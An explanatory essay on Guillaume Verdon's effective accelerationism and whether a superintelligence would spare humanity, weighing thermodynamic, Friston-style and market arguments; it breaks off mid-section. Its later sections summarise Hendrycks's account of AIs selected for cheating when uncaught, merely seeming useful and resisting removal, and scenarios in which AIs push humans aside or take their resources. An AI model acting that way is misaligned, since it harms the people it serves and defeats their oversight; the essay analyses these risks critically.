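# Guillaume Verdon and effective accelerationism on whether superintelligence would preserve humanity

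## Verdon, effective accelerationism, and the question of human survival

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that wants technology, above all AI, to advance faster. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who posts on the social network X as "Beff Jezos", co-founded it in 2022. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI. Verdon thinks that ever more capable AI is coming whether or not people want it, and that they should embrace it. His critics ask whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, would leave humans alive or use the matter and energy they depend on for something else.

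The usual argument for fearing superintelligence is that an AI with almost any goal, such as proving theorems or making paperclips, could better achieve it by getting more energy, raw material and computers, and by making sure nobody switches it off. Very different goals therefore lead to the same intermediate steps, a pattern the philosopher Nick Bostrom named instrumental convergence. Humans need farmland, sunlight, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, which tie up resources the AI could use. An AI that gave human life no weight would have no reason to leave those resources alone, even if it had no malice toward people. The argument fails if the AI cares about people, or if rivals or human institutions can stop it from taking what it wants.

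Verdon opposes this argument but accepts a good part of it. He believes that anything lifelike has to capture energy to maintain itself and grow, and that smarter things capture more. However, he denies that today's machines have any such drive of their own. In July 2026 he told the physicist Stephen Hsu, who hosts the podcast Manifold, that current AIs start up, do a bit of work from a set of notes and shut down again, with little or no interest in persisting. He allowed that this could change. If it did, he said, people who want to unplug the machines and bomb the data centres would bring about the war they fear. He calls this hyperstition, a belief that helps to make itself true by changing what people do.

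### The physicist and the movement

Verdon began in theoretical physics, working on black holes and the early universe, then moved to quantum machine learning, which brings learning algorithms to quantum computers. One of his first papers in the field proposed a quantum counterpart to backpropagation, the standard way of training a neural network by passing its errors back through the layers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, he says such algorithms would need extremely large computing resources to run on any quantum computer then planned. While at the University of Waterloo, he also helped start TensorFlow Quantum, a software project for quantum machine learning. The investor Joe Lonsdale says in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* that Verdon was the quantum deep learning lead at Google X, Google's laboratory for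 secretive long-range projects, under co-founder Sergey Brin.

After about eight years, Verdon grew tired of timelines that had started to remind him of nuclear fusion. He decided that the physics most relevant to life and computing was thermodynamics, the study of heat, work and disorder. So he quit, moved back in with his parents, sold his car and bought about $100,000 worth of graphics processors.

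Extropic, the company that came out of this, designs chips that use the random noise in electronic circuits instead of suppressing it. It had raised about $14 million in seed funding by December 2024, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*. In July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce, which is a statement of plans rather than funding received. Its Z1 chip consists of elements that flip between 0 and 1 at random, with adjustable odds. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026), a research post from September, reports more than a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency over graphics processors for models resembling the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. In the same post the company describes its goal as "the ultimate physical substrate for intelligence", where "substrate" means the material a mind runs on.

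Verdon's business closely fits his philosophy. On Manifold, he described the ultimate good as more intelligence for civilisation, which he calculates as the power civilisation uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. His company, Extropic, works on the second factor. He admits he is biased when he predicts that this kind of computing will drive the next AI boom, and his philosophy probably warrants caution for the same reason.

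E/acc developed alongside the company. Verdon felt watched at Google X, where he could not talk about his work, and he opened an anonymous account to think in public. He picked the name Beff Jezos so that people would place him at Amazon. He announced the movement in a tweet in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that he later admitted the tweet was a bit of a "shitpost". The first blog post, by a collaborator called Swarthy, grew out of long conversations in Twitter's live audio rooms. In July 2022, Verdon and another pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

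That document is a list of short points that moves from physics to politics. On this account, life arose because matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more, an idea called dissipative adaptation. Evolution, intelligence and capitalism are later forms of the same process, and capitalism steers resources towards whatever helps civilisation grow. The practical advice is to stop trying to control all this from the top. Another early post, which Fridman read out during his interview, is more concrete and lists four goals: harness more energy, increase human flourishing through population and economic growth, create artificial general intelligence, and spread beyond the Earth.

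Human flourishing was among e/acc's stated goals. The New Atlantis reports that both founders repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering" and objected only to letting fear guide the work. Prominent investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan adopted the label on these terms, and it would be wrong to describe e/acc as a movement of people who want everyone dead.

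In December 2023 Forbes identified Verdon as the person behind Beff Jezos, partly by comparing recordings of his voice, and Verdon confirmed it. He told Manifold that Jezos was an "instrumental character", and that he deliberately took the position furthest from the prevailing one because Twitter's algorithm rewarded extremes. His long interviews are therefore better evidence of what he believes than his tweets are. The 2022 document falls somewhere in between, because it is brash but reads as a serious attempt to set out a view.

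### Three meanings of survival

People who argue over whether AI would preserve humanity often have different outcomes in mind. At least three are in play.

1. Biological humans continue. People with human bodies go on living and having children, whatever else shares the world with them.
2. Humans continue in altered or merged form. They rewrite their genes, join their brains to machines or copy their minds onto computers, and some thread of memory, personality or descent connects them to the people of today.
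3. Only intelligence or consciousness continues. Machines go on thinking, and perhaps feeling, after the last human and the last altered human have gone.

Émile P. Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's futurism, draws a similar distinction. "AI successionists" regard AI as humanity's rightful heir even if people go extinct. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many technologists who reject that view still want posthumans to replace the biological species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Torres counts both camps as favouring extinction. The obvious reply is that a species whose members all chose to change has not died in the sense most people dread. The strength of that reply depends on whether everyone really gets the choice and what happens to those who refuse.

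Survival in altered form also covers a wide range of outcomes. Verdon already regards people with phones and smartwatches as hybrids, and he would happily upload his own mind to a computer. An upload, unlike a person with a phone, is not a biological human, so a forecast that people will merge with machines is hard to assess without knowing how far the merging goes.

These categories also do not specify how well anyone would live. If machines kept a few thousand people in a reserve out of curiosity, that would count as biological survival.

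### What Verdon has answered

His statements on the matter, in order:

- July 2022. According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon counts himself among its post-humanists, who hold that intelligence must move to non-biological material if it is to spread to the stars.
- December 2023. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he says that the most likely future is one where humans augment themselves with AI, and that AI with no biological anchor will exist alongside them. He declines to give a p(doom), his probability that AI kills all or most humans, because he thinks the future too chaotic for such estimates.
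- July 2026. On Manifold his message is "accelerate or die": humans who stay as they are gradually lose out and disappear, while others change their genes quickly or merge with machines. Purely synthetic minds will exist too, and he expects life to take all of these paths whatever anyone does.

In April 2026 Verdon also debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). They discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress and who would benefit from it, which is related to but distinct from the question of whether superintelligence would preserve humanity.

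The three answers can be reconciled, because in 2022 Verdon was describing his loyalties and in the two interviews he was mostly predicting what will happen. Someone can have no special attachment to biology and still expect biological people to survive for a long time. His tone towards biology has, if anything, warmed. In 2026 he called it "totally underexplored", pointed out that a brilliant human brain runs on 20 watts, and said that the climb to greater power need not mean leaving our brains behind.

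Still, Verdon never promises biological survival, and he changed the subject slightly when Hsu pressed him on it. Hsu raised the view of people who would veto any future in which the human body disappears. Verdon answered that genes would drift even if people shut down every machine, so nothing can preserve humanity exactly as it is. That is true over many thousands of years, but the people Hsu was speaking for are worried about being killed in the next few decades, which is different from having descendants who look strange.

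Verdon also worries about a catastrophe. He thinks the greatest danger is one company or state having far better AI than everyone else and using it to dominate them. The victims would be biological humans, and he clearly cares what happens to them.

### Entropy, free energy and the Kardashev scale

Verdon's reasons for expecting growth rest on a few physical concepts, which he tends to gloss loosely in conversation.

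Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's visible state. Gas spread through a room has vastly more possible arrangements than the same gas squeezed into one corner, so its entropy is higher. Gas spreads out because nearly all its possible arrangements are spread-out ones. Entropy is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements (taken as equally likely) and k is a constant. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not, on average, fall. Entropy can fall in one place as long as it rises at least as much somewhere else. A refrigerator works this way, and so does an animal, which keeps its body in order by giving off heat and waste.

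Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. For a system at fixed temperature and volume, it is F = U − TS, where U is total energy, T is temperature and S is entropy. Verdon told Manifold that it is "energy minus entropy", which leaves out the temperature and subtracts two quantities with different units. That is a forgivable slip in speech, but the temperature matters. The sea contains an enormous amount of heat, but a ship cannot run its engines on it without something colder to dump heat into.

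Sunlight shows why free energy matters more than total energy. The Earth sends about as much energy back into space as it receives, so life cannot be using energy up. The energy arrives as high-energy photons and leaves as roughly twenty times as many low-energy infrared photons, which carry away far more entropy. Life runs on the free energy that this difference makes available. Nearly all human food depends on it, and a superintelligence with solar panels would draw on the same supply.

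"Free energy" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. Verdon also borrows from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who uses "free energy" for a statistical quantity that measures, roughly, how poorly an organism's internal model accounts for its sensory input. Organisms try to keep Friston's free energy low, but they try to acquire the thermodynamic kind. Verdon says that success at one goes with success at the other, which may often be true but needs its own argument.

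The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, ranks civilisations by the power they use. In Verdon's version, a Type I civilisation uses as much power as all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, a Type II as much as the whole output of the Sun, and a Type III as much as the output of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan expressed the scale as K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, where P is power in watts, so each whole step means ten billion times more power. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives K ≈ 0.73. The sunlight striking the Earth is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than eight thousand times as much.

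Since the scale counts only watts, a galaxy containing only machines ranks as high as a galaxy full of people using the same power. Moving up the scale could also harm biological humans. If a civilisation reached Verdon's Type I with fusion reactors on the Earth's surface, almost all of that power would become heat, adding to the heat from the Sun. A simple radiation balance gives a resulting warming of more than 60 °C. If the civilisation took the power from sunlight instead, it would leave almost no light for plants. In either case, biological humans could not live in the open.

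Verdon imagines moving much of the computing into a swarm of satellites around the Sun, which he told Hsu would put less stress on the Earth's resources. This could physically solve the problem, provided that whoever builds the swarm leaves enough sunlight for the Earth. Leaving that sunlight would not raise a civilisation's Kardashev rating.

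## The thermodynamic argument that intelligence will grow

Verdon expects civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale because he thinks physical law makes growth likely, whether or not anyone approves of it. He and Bayeslord set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It runs from simple matter up to whole societies:

1. Driven matter. The chain starts with dissipative adaptation in matter that has a steady supply of energy.
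2. Life. Some arrangements preserve and copy themselves. More copies burn free energy faster, so copying is "more optimal, thermodynamically speaking".
3. Evolution. Arrangements that are better at copying themselves become more common, which the two founders treat as a special case of the same tendency.
4. Intelligence. A clever animal can spot a pattern and find food today, where evolution would need many generations to produce the right instinct. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale.
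5. Firms and states. These are "meta-organisms" made of many people, and they compete for resources as organisms do.
6. Civilisation. With capitalism allotting resources among firms and states, civilisation itself works as an intelligence that finds energy and grows on it.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim about driven matter. Verdon and Bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures where matter has adapted to capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy. Verdon repeated this on the Lex Fridman Podcast and pointed out that a person produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass. If he is right, anyone trying to hold back civilisations that are more intelligent and use more energy is very unlikely to succeed.

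The later steps of the argument are less rigorous. Intelligence often helps animals find food, but that is an observation from biology, and no equation of thermodynamics contains a term for intelligence. Verdon often describes life as a kind of fire that seeks out free energy. But wildfires spread to new fuel and release enormous amounts of heat before they go out, all without intelligence.

### The heat cost of making a copy

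Verdon takes his physics from Jeremy England, who was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he developed these ideas. England in turn started from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine filming some process and playing the film backwards. The Crooks relation gives the odds of seeing the forward version rather than the backward one:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

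P(forward) is the probability that a system follows a particular path from its starting point. P(reverse) is the probability that it retraces that path from the end. Q is the heat that the forward path releases into the surroundings, T is their temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, the same k as in the formula for entropy. A path that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as its reverse. A billiard ball that rolls to a stop from walking pace releases about 2 × 10¹⁹ kT, so the reverse, in which heat from the cloth sets the ball rolling, is so unlikely that nobody has seen it happen.

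England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended this from single microscopic paths to events such as one bacterium becoming two. Here the reverse event is a newly made copy turning back into the ingredients it came from. For a simple replicator, meaning anything that makes copies of itself, he obtained

Q/T + ΔS ≥ k ln(g/δ)

Q is now the heat released in making one copy, and ΔS is the change in internal entropy as the ingredients become a copy. Each replicator makes copies at rate g, and copies decay at rate δ. The left side is the total entropy that copying produces, and the formula sets a minimum for it. That minimum rises if the replicator copies itself faster or if its copies last longer.

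England's simplest example is an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour by joining two shorter pieces. The joint takes about four years to break in water, so g/δ is roughly four years divided by one hour, or 35,000, and its natural logarithm is about 10.5. If the internal entropy barely changes, as England assumes, each copy must release at least 10.5 kT of heat, which he gives as 7 kilocalories per mole. The real reaction releases about 10, fairly close to the minimum. For DNA, the corresponding lifetime is about 30 million years, and the same calculation gives a minimum of 16 kilocalories per mole. The reaction can't supply that much, so DNA could not copy itself this way at this speed.

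For the bacterium *E. coli*, England needed the probability of a new cell falling apart into food, which no one has ever observed. He reasoned that this must be less likely than all 1.6 billion of the bonds holding its proteins together breaking by chance. A single bond lasts about 600 years, and the cell divides every 20 minutes. This gives a minimum of about 42 kT of heat per bond, while a real cell gives off about 220 kT, less than six times the minimum. England thought this remarkably efficient for an organism that also has to cope with many other environments. His 2012 preprint had put the ratio below three, which suggests how rough the estimate is.

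*Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) identifies a problem with reading the formula as a law about growth and death. England's δ refers to a copy turning back into its exact original ingredients. A replicator speeds up its own production, and anything that speeds up a reaction also speeds up the reverse reaction. So if replicators mostly form by copying, any that turn back into ingredients mostly do so by "uncopying", which needs a second replicator to be present. The rate per individual then depends on how crowded the population is, so it cannot be the fixed δ in the formula.

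Real bacteria die in other ways, which leave waste behind, and the rate of those deaths has no general connection to the heat of copying. Kolchinsky put the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into the formula. It gives a minimum of 7.6 kT of heat for copying an entire cell, less than the energy a cell gets from one molecule of its chemical fuel, ATP. The actual heat is more than 40 billion times greater, so the bound in this form has practically no bearing on how bacteria live.

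The underlying physics is sound, and the problems are in what people infer from it. Kolchinsky does not dispute the more basic inequality between entropy and irreversibility. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015), a mathematical note on England's paper, rederives his relation using deterministic rather than random dynamics.

### From a minimum cost to a favoured future

Even if England's bound applied perfectly to every living thing, it would only set a minimum on the energy each must dissipate. It would not imply that organisms benefit from dissipating more.

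England's work partly supports Verdon's argument. If two replicators have the same durability and internal entropy, the one that releases more heat has a higher maximum growth rate. But a replicator can also grow faster while releasing the same heat if it is simpler or less durable, as RNA is compared with DNA. England adds that thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster without releasing more heat. He expects slow steps in its chemistry, such as building proteins accurately, to limit its growth much more than thermodynamics does.

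The Crooks relation has a related limitation, because it compares a path with its own reverse. Verdon needs to compare rival futures. To do that, take a starting state A and two possible outcomes, B and C, write the relation once for each and divide. In the simplest case, where every route to a given outcome releases the same heat, the result is

P(A→B) / P(A→C) = [P(B→A) / P(C→A)] × e^((Q_B − Q_C)/kT)

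Verdon presumably has the exponential on the right in mind. If B releases 10 kT more heat than C, this term multiplies the odds of B relative to C by 22,000. But the fraction in square brackets matters just as much. If the system is also e¹² (about 160,000) times less likely to get back to A from B than from C, then C is about seven times as likely as B, even though it releases less heat.

Burning a wooden table in a room full of oxygen would produce a great deal of heat and entropy, but the table can last for centuries because wood and oxygen react extremely slowly at room temperature. Predicting which outcome will happen, and when, requires reaction rates, which belong to kinetics rather than thermodynamics. Predicting the origin of replicators requires them too. *Design of conditions for self-replication* (2017), from MIT's Physics of Living Systems group, analysed a toy chemical model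 and found that the share of fast reactions and the spread of reaction rates could control whether self-replication emerged.

England and his collaborators later compared outcomes directly, and e/acc relies on that work. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) gives a general argument that matter under a time-varying outside force should tend to pass through organised states that are unusually good at absorbing and dissipating energy from that force. Nothing in the system has to copy itself for this to happen, which fits Verdon's idea that evolution is one case of something broader.

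*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a reply to e/acc on the forum LessWrong, accepts the derivation but disputes how much it can predict. The formula for comparing two outcomes has four terms. Other things being equal, an outcome is more likely if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, is easier to reverse, dissipates more work on average, or does so more consistently along different routes. Verdon's argument uses only the average dissipation. For something as complicated as a planet, nobody can calculate the other three terms without studying the chemistry and biology in detail, and by then the formula adds little.

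England seems to have recognized that people could read too much into his idea. A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a 2015 article in which England wrote that it "should seem like too simple an idea to be true". One complication he mentioned is that rare paths with very low dissipation can upset the averages.

Life may not produce much more entropy than its absence would. The LessWrong reply gives the example of a tree sealed off from everything except light and heat. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it lands on the leaves or on bare soil. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives about the same total sunlight, and it turns that into heat without any life. Verdon's comparison between a person and a rock has the same weakness, since the person's food would have given off similar heat if left to rot.

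Life makes a bigger difference where free energy would otherwise stay stored. Humans dig up coal and split uranium that might have sat in the ground for many millions of years. Verdon could fairly answer that he means exactly this energy, and that getting at it takes intelligence. But the fact that intelligence can release this energy does not make it probable that matter will become intelligent, or that intelligent beings will keep expanding.

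His phrase about what "the universe" favours also goes beyond the theory. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* concerns systems that receive energy from outside. The Earth receives energy from the Sun, but the universe as a whole has no known outside supply. And if the universe did favour whatever produces the most entropy, it would favour matter falling into black holes over life. England's figures for *E. coli* imply that growing a kilogram of bacteria by dry weight produces very roughly 10²⁷ k of entropy. Dropping a kilogram of anything into a black hole of ten solar masses produces about 10⁴⁸ k, a billion trillion times as much.

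Some researchers defend a stronger principle that would support more of Verdon's case. *Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems* (2026) proposes that the processes that can dissipate free energy fastest win evolutionary competition, though it presents this as an expectation. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) reports experiments on structures that form spontaneously as energy flows through a system. The structures competed for free energy, and the result was "winner-takes-all". The proposed explanation is that the more efficient structures use up the local supply until rivals can no longer develop.

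That mechanism is believable, and something similar happens when tall trees shade out seedlings. It works when competitors depend on the same supply and the one that consumes the most can get to it first. But many organisms succeed in other ways. A bacterial spore, for example, can survive for years on almost no energy until conditions improve.

### Persistence and Friston's free energy

By 2026 Verdon was putting more weight on persistence, meaning how long a system keeps itself going. On Manifold he argued that every system has to predict its surroundings well enough to avoid surprises that would destroy it, and that it has to get smarter as those surroundings grow more complex. He used Friston's work to link this to capturing more free energy, and he called the resulting progress inevitable.

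This is a better argument than the one about entropy, because it is closer to ordinary natural selection and does not require the universe to prefer anything. But persistence alone does not favour intelligence either. Some rocks in northern Canada are about four billion years old. Bacteria have existed for most of that time and have stayed simple, while many cleverer animals have gone extinct. Arms races do sometimes favour intelligence, as they may have done for predators and their prey, but this depends on the resources a brain needs and on what else might work.

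Friston's statistical free energy is built on surprise, which is −ln p(o), where o is what a system senses and p(o) is the probability its internal model gives to sensing it. If the model gives an observation a probability of one half, the surprise is about 0.7. At one in eight it is about 2.1. Calculating surprise exactly is usually too hard, because it means adding up every hidden cause that might have produced the observation. Friston therefore uses a quantity that is easier to handle:

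F = −ln p(o) + D

D measures how far the system's current beliefs about those causes are from the best beliefs its model allows. D is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprise, and reducing F lowers the upper limit on surprise. An animal can reduce F by changing its beliefs or by acting so that the world matches them, as when a cold animal moves into the sun. F is a unitless number calculated from probabilities, and it doesn't involve physical energy or temperature.

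*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), which proposes growing AI out of many small competing units, applies the idea much as Verdon does. Units that happen to minimise F persist, and the others cease to exist. Friston's circle often describes the principle more generally. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) call it a mathematical statement, or indeed a physical principle, that offers a way of modelling physical things. Albarracin and Sakthivadivel (2025) write in *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems* that it is about "existence and identity". A principle that covers whatever exists is too broad to show that smarter things will take over from simpler ones.

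It is reasonable to link the two kinds of free energy, because an animal that needs fuel has to predict well enough to find it. A deer that cannot predict where the grass is will starve. But the deer needs only enough grass, and eating more does not keep improving its predictions. Critics of Friston have long asked why a creature that wants to avoid surprise does not sit in a dark, quiet room. The usual answer is that its body expects to be fed, so hunger would be a surprise. If so, its appetite comes from the needs of its body. An AI with a guaranteed electricity supply and a predictable job could keep F low without seeking more energy, whereas Verdon's argument requires systems that keep seeking more.

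He may have an answer to this. He told Manifold that he had teamed up with people from Friston's lab to formalise the framework and that papers were on the way. None appears to have come out as of early December 2026, so the connection between Friston's mathematics and the Kardashev scale still rests mostly on remarks in interviews.

### What the argument would favour

Even if every step held, the systems best at capturing energy and lasting would come out ahead. Humans have been very good at both compared with other animals, but the argument doesn't refer to humans. Verdon and Bayeslord write in the *Notes* that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" because they are better at finding and using resources. If machines became the higher form, the same reasoning would favour them over people. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* also makes this objection,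 saying that the best possible replicator might be a mindless paperclip-making AI.

The *Notes* address a version of that worry. The founders say there is no need to fear "zombie" intelligences, which would be highly capable but have no inner experience, because conscious minds would outcompete them. The only support they give for this is their view that consciousness comes with enough scale and optimisation. So the physics does not guarantee that consciousness will survive, let alone that people will.

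The thermodynamic principle could even count against people. If the winner-takes-all experiments are a good guide to larger systems, whatever captures free energy most effectively tends to starve its competitors. That would be a reason to worry about a superintelligence that competed with people for sunlight. Verdon expects biological humans, hybrids and machines to coexist, but he would need another argument to explain why the strongest of them would leave enough energy for the rest.

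The founders also write that if every species in our evolutionary tree had been scared of "evolutionary forks from itself", human intelligence and civilisation would never have emerged. That is probably true, but earlier human species such as *Homo erectus* are now extinct.

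## Why Verdon expects humans to be carried along by markets and machines

Verdon also makes an argument that draws more on economics than on physics. He thinks that buyers will pick AIs that serve them, that trade can restrain even superhuman intelligences, and that people who augment themselves with AI can compete with AI alone. He adds that today's machines have almost no drive to survive. If he is right, people could share the world with far stronger minds without relying on their kindness.

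### Wolves, dogs and the market for AI

On his podcast, Lex Fridman asked Verdon whether evolution among AIs might leave humans behind. Verdon answered that people supply the selection pressure, because companies keep running the models that customers find useful and shut down the rest, much as people bred wolves into dogs. He also thinks that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does. Customers would then avoid unreliable models, and independent auditors would appear because buyers would want proof of reliability.

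This describes today's market fairly well. A coding agent that deletes its users' files will lose customers, so its maker has a strong reason to fix it.

Fridman's question came from Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the same market also rewards much worse traits. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI models meet all three conditions, since developers copy what worked in the last successful model.

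If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI not to get caught, the rival will tend to make more money because its AI can also cheat when cheating is safe. An AI that merely seems useful can sell as well as one that is useful, and an AI that a firm can't easily remove will stay in use longer. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they spread the AI at other people's expense, whether or not the AI intends anything.

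He also tells a story about a dog that pulled a drowning child from the Seine in Paris in 1908 and was given a steak. The dog kept rescuing children and getting steaks until people worked out that it was pushing the children in. The story may be embellished, but the problem is real, because an owner can only reward the behavior they see.

Domestication worked because people could watch how dogs behaved, decided which ones bred, and remained much smarter than them. People would probably lose all of these advantages with a superintelligence. Its buyers couldn't check much of its work, and it could help design its own successors.

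Buyers may also knowingly accept a danger to everyone else. Hendrycks imagines a government that will certainly lose a war unless it gives its AI weapons more autonomy, at a 10% risk of losing control of them. Many governments would accept that risk. Liability wouldn't deter them much, because nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Verdon's answer works best for faults that customers notice and survive.

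### Fisher's theorem and variance

Verdon wants this market to have as much variance as possible, meaning diversity among ideas, firms, technologies and genes. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and Bayeslord base this on the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its simplest form,

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

Here w is an individual's fitness (the number of copies of itself it leaves), w̄ is the population's average fitness, Var(w) is the variance in fitness, and Δw̄ is the change in average fitness over one generation. The formula assumes that offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly and that the environment stays the same.

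Suppose half of a population doubles each generation and the other half triples. Average fitness is 2.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average should rise by 0.1. After one generation the triplers make up 60% of the population, and the average is 2.6. If every individual had left 2.5 copies, the average would have stayed at 2.5.

Verdon is right that a population needs variance to adapt by selection. Hendrycks also cites the theorem to argue that a varied population of AIs would be adaptable. But the theorem describes average fitness, and doesn't imply that any particular member will survive. If people double each generation and machines triple, people fall from half of the population to under 2% in ten generations, while average fitness keeps rising. Selection also uses up the variance that Verdon values, because the population ends up nearly all machines unless new types keep appearing.

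Falling to a 2% share need not be a disaster. Verdon told Fridman that "we may dilute ourselves" and that many workers may be AIs, but he expected people to prosper anyway. In the example, the doublers still multiply about a thousandfold over the ten generations. A shrinking share is harmless as long as there is room for everyone, but once land or energy runs short, the triplers can keep growing only by displacing the doublers.

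On Manifold, Hsu suggested that worried people would accept plenty of variance if the risk of a very bad outcome for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that they can't make that trade, because disruptive inventions also come from the unlikely extremes. This seems too strong, since drug companies still invent new drugs even though regulators stop them from selling untested compounds. Selection among companies also works because new ones replace those that go bankrupt, and nothing would replace humanity that way.

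### Companies and their need for people

Verdon regards large companies as superintelligences that combine people, computers and procedures. They are greedy, but to make money they have to offer something others want. He said on Manifold that this is how capitalism turns self-interest into a sort of "emergent altruism". He expects trade to align people and machines in the same way.

The precedent is partly encouraging. Amazon can do things that no individual could, and most of its customers are glad it exists. But it needs workers, who can quit or talk to journalists, and customers with money to spend. It also operates under laws that people write and enforce.

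In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies serve people largely because they depend on people's labour. As AIs take over the work, even without rebelling, most people lose the wages that gave them a say in what firms produce, and a government that gets its taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content.

Suppose most buyers are AIs as well. An AI running a chip factory would buy electricity, transport and repairs from AIs running other firms. Verdon's market would still select useful products, but they would be useful to machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a scenario by researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer dealing with one another because it is quicker. Eventually their industries can "fully sustain a non-human economy", and humanity dies out.

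People could live without wages if they owned enough of the companies, as many pensioners already do. They might also stop the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could plausibly interrupt it, either because angry voters shut down data centres or because a collapse in consumer spending reduces investment. This would have to happen while voters and consumers still had influence.

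### Trade and the cost of staying alive

Defenders of trade answer the fear of stronger competitors with the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 loaves of bread or 100 machine parts, and a person can make one loaf or one part. To make a part, the AI gives up ten loaves and the person gives up one. The person should therefore make parts and trade them for bread. If a part trades for five loaves, the person gets five loaves for an hour's work instead of one. The AI gains too, because it can bake five loaves in 18 seconds, while making the part itself would take 36.

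But the person also needs land and energy to stay alive. In an eight-hour day they make eight parts. Suppose the land and energy that support them for that day could instead run an AI for six minutes, long enough to make ten parts. The AI's owner could pay almost ten parts for those resources, while the person could offer at most eight. Both sides would still gain by swapping parts for bread, but the person would lose the land and energy and starve.

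The real gap could be far larger. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels covering half of that would produce about 40 kilowatts on average, enough to run and cool about twenty of today's top AI chips.

Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the price of their hay. Horses owned nothing, but if the person in the example owned the land and energy, they could rent them to the AI for nearly ten parts a day and buy almost fifty loaves without working. Survival through trade therefore depends less on what people can make than on whether stronger parties respect what they own.

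Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that humans would be carried along. His 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* disputes a claim he says is common among e/accs, that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would lose that fraction of the sunlight by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, who does not give $77 to everyone who would like it, even though $77 is about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune.

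People could not buy the sunlight either. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to get $77 from Arnault by selling him a biscuit, which fails if Arnault can buy the same biscuit for less elsewhere. He adds that Ricardo's arithmetic applies only if everyone's labour continues to exist.

Some of Yudkowsky's critics object that letting people keep sunlight they already have is a smaller favour than giving them something new. People might also fight for it, and a war could use up more of the AI's resources than the sunlight is worth. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that a superintelligence might care about people a little, and that could be enough when sparing the sunlight would require so little of it. Yudkowsky's essay concerns AIs that do not care about people at all. He says in passing that developers cannot make a superintelligence care about people, but leaves the argument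 for that to other work.

The price does depend on the engineering. The gap has to move with the Earth. If the builders instead kept the whole band around the Earth's orbit clear all year, the cost would rise about a hundred thousand times, to some $7 million of Arnault's money, which is still a tiny part of his fortune.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, thinks AIs could have a selfish reason to respect human property. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues for letting AIs own property. They would then rely on the same rules as people, so robbing people would put their own property at risk.

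The interview also covers a hard case for this view, the British settlement of Tasmania. The settlers took the island from its Aboriginal inhabitants while continuing to respect one another's land titles. Assadi's proposal would protect people better than comparative advantage does, because it doesn't depend on their work being worth much. But it could fail if AIs found it easy to agree to rob only humans.

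### Merging and the other routes

Verdon advises people who fear the competition to join it. He sees three alternatives to staying the same and dying out: rapid genetic change, merging with machines, and wholly synthetic minds.

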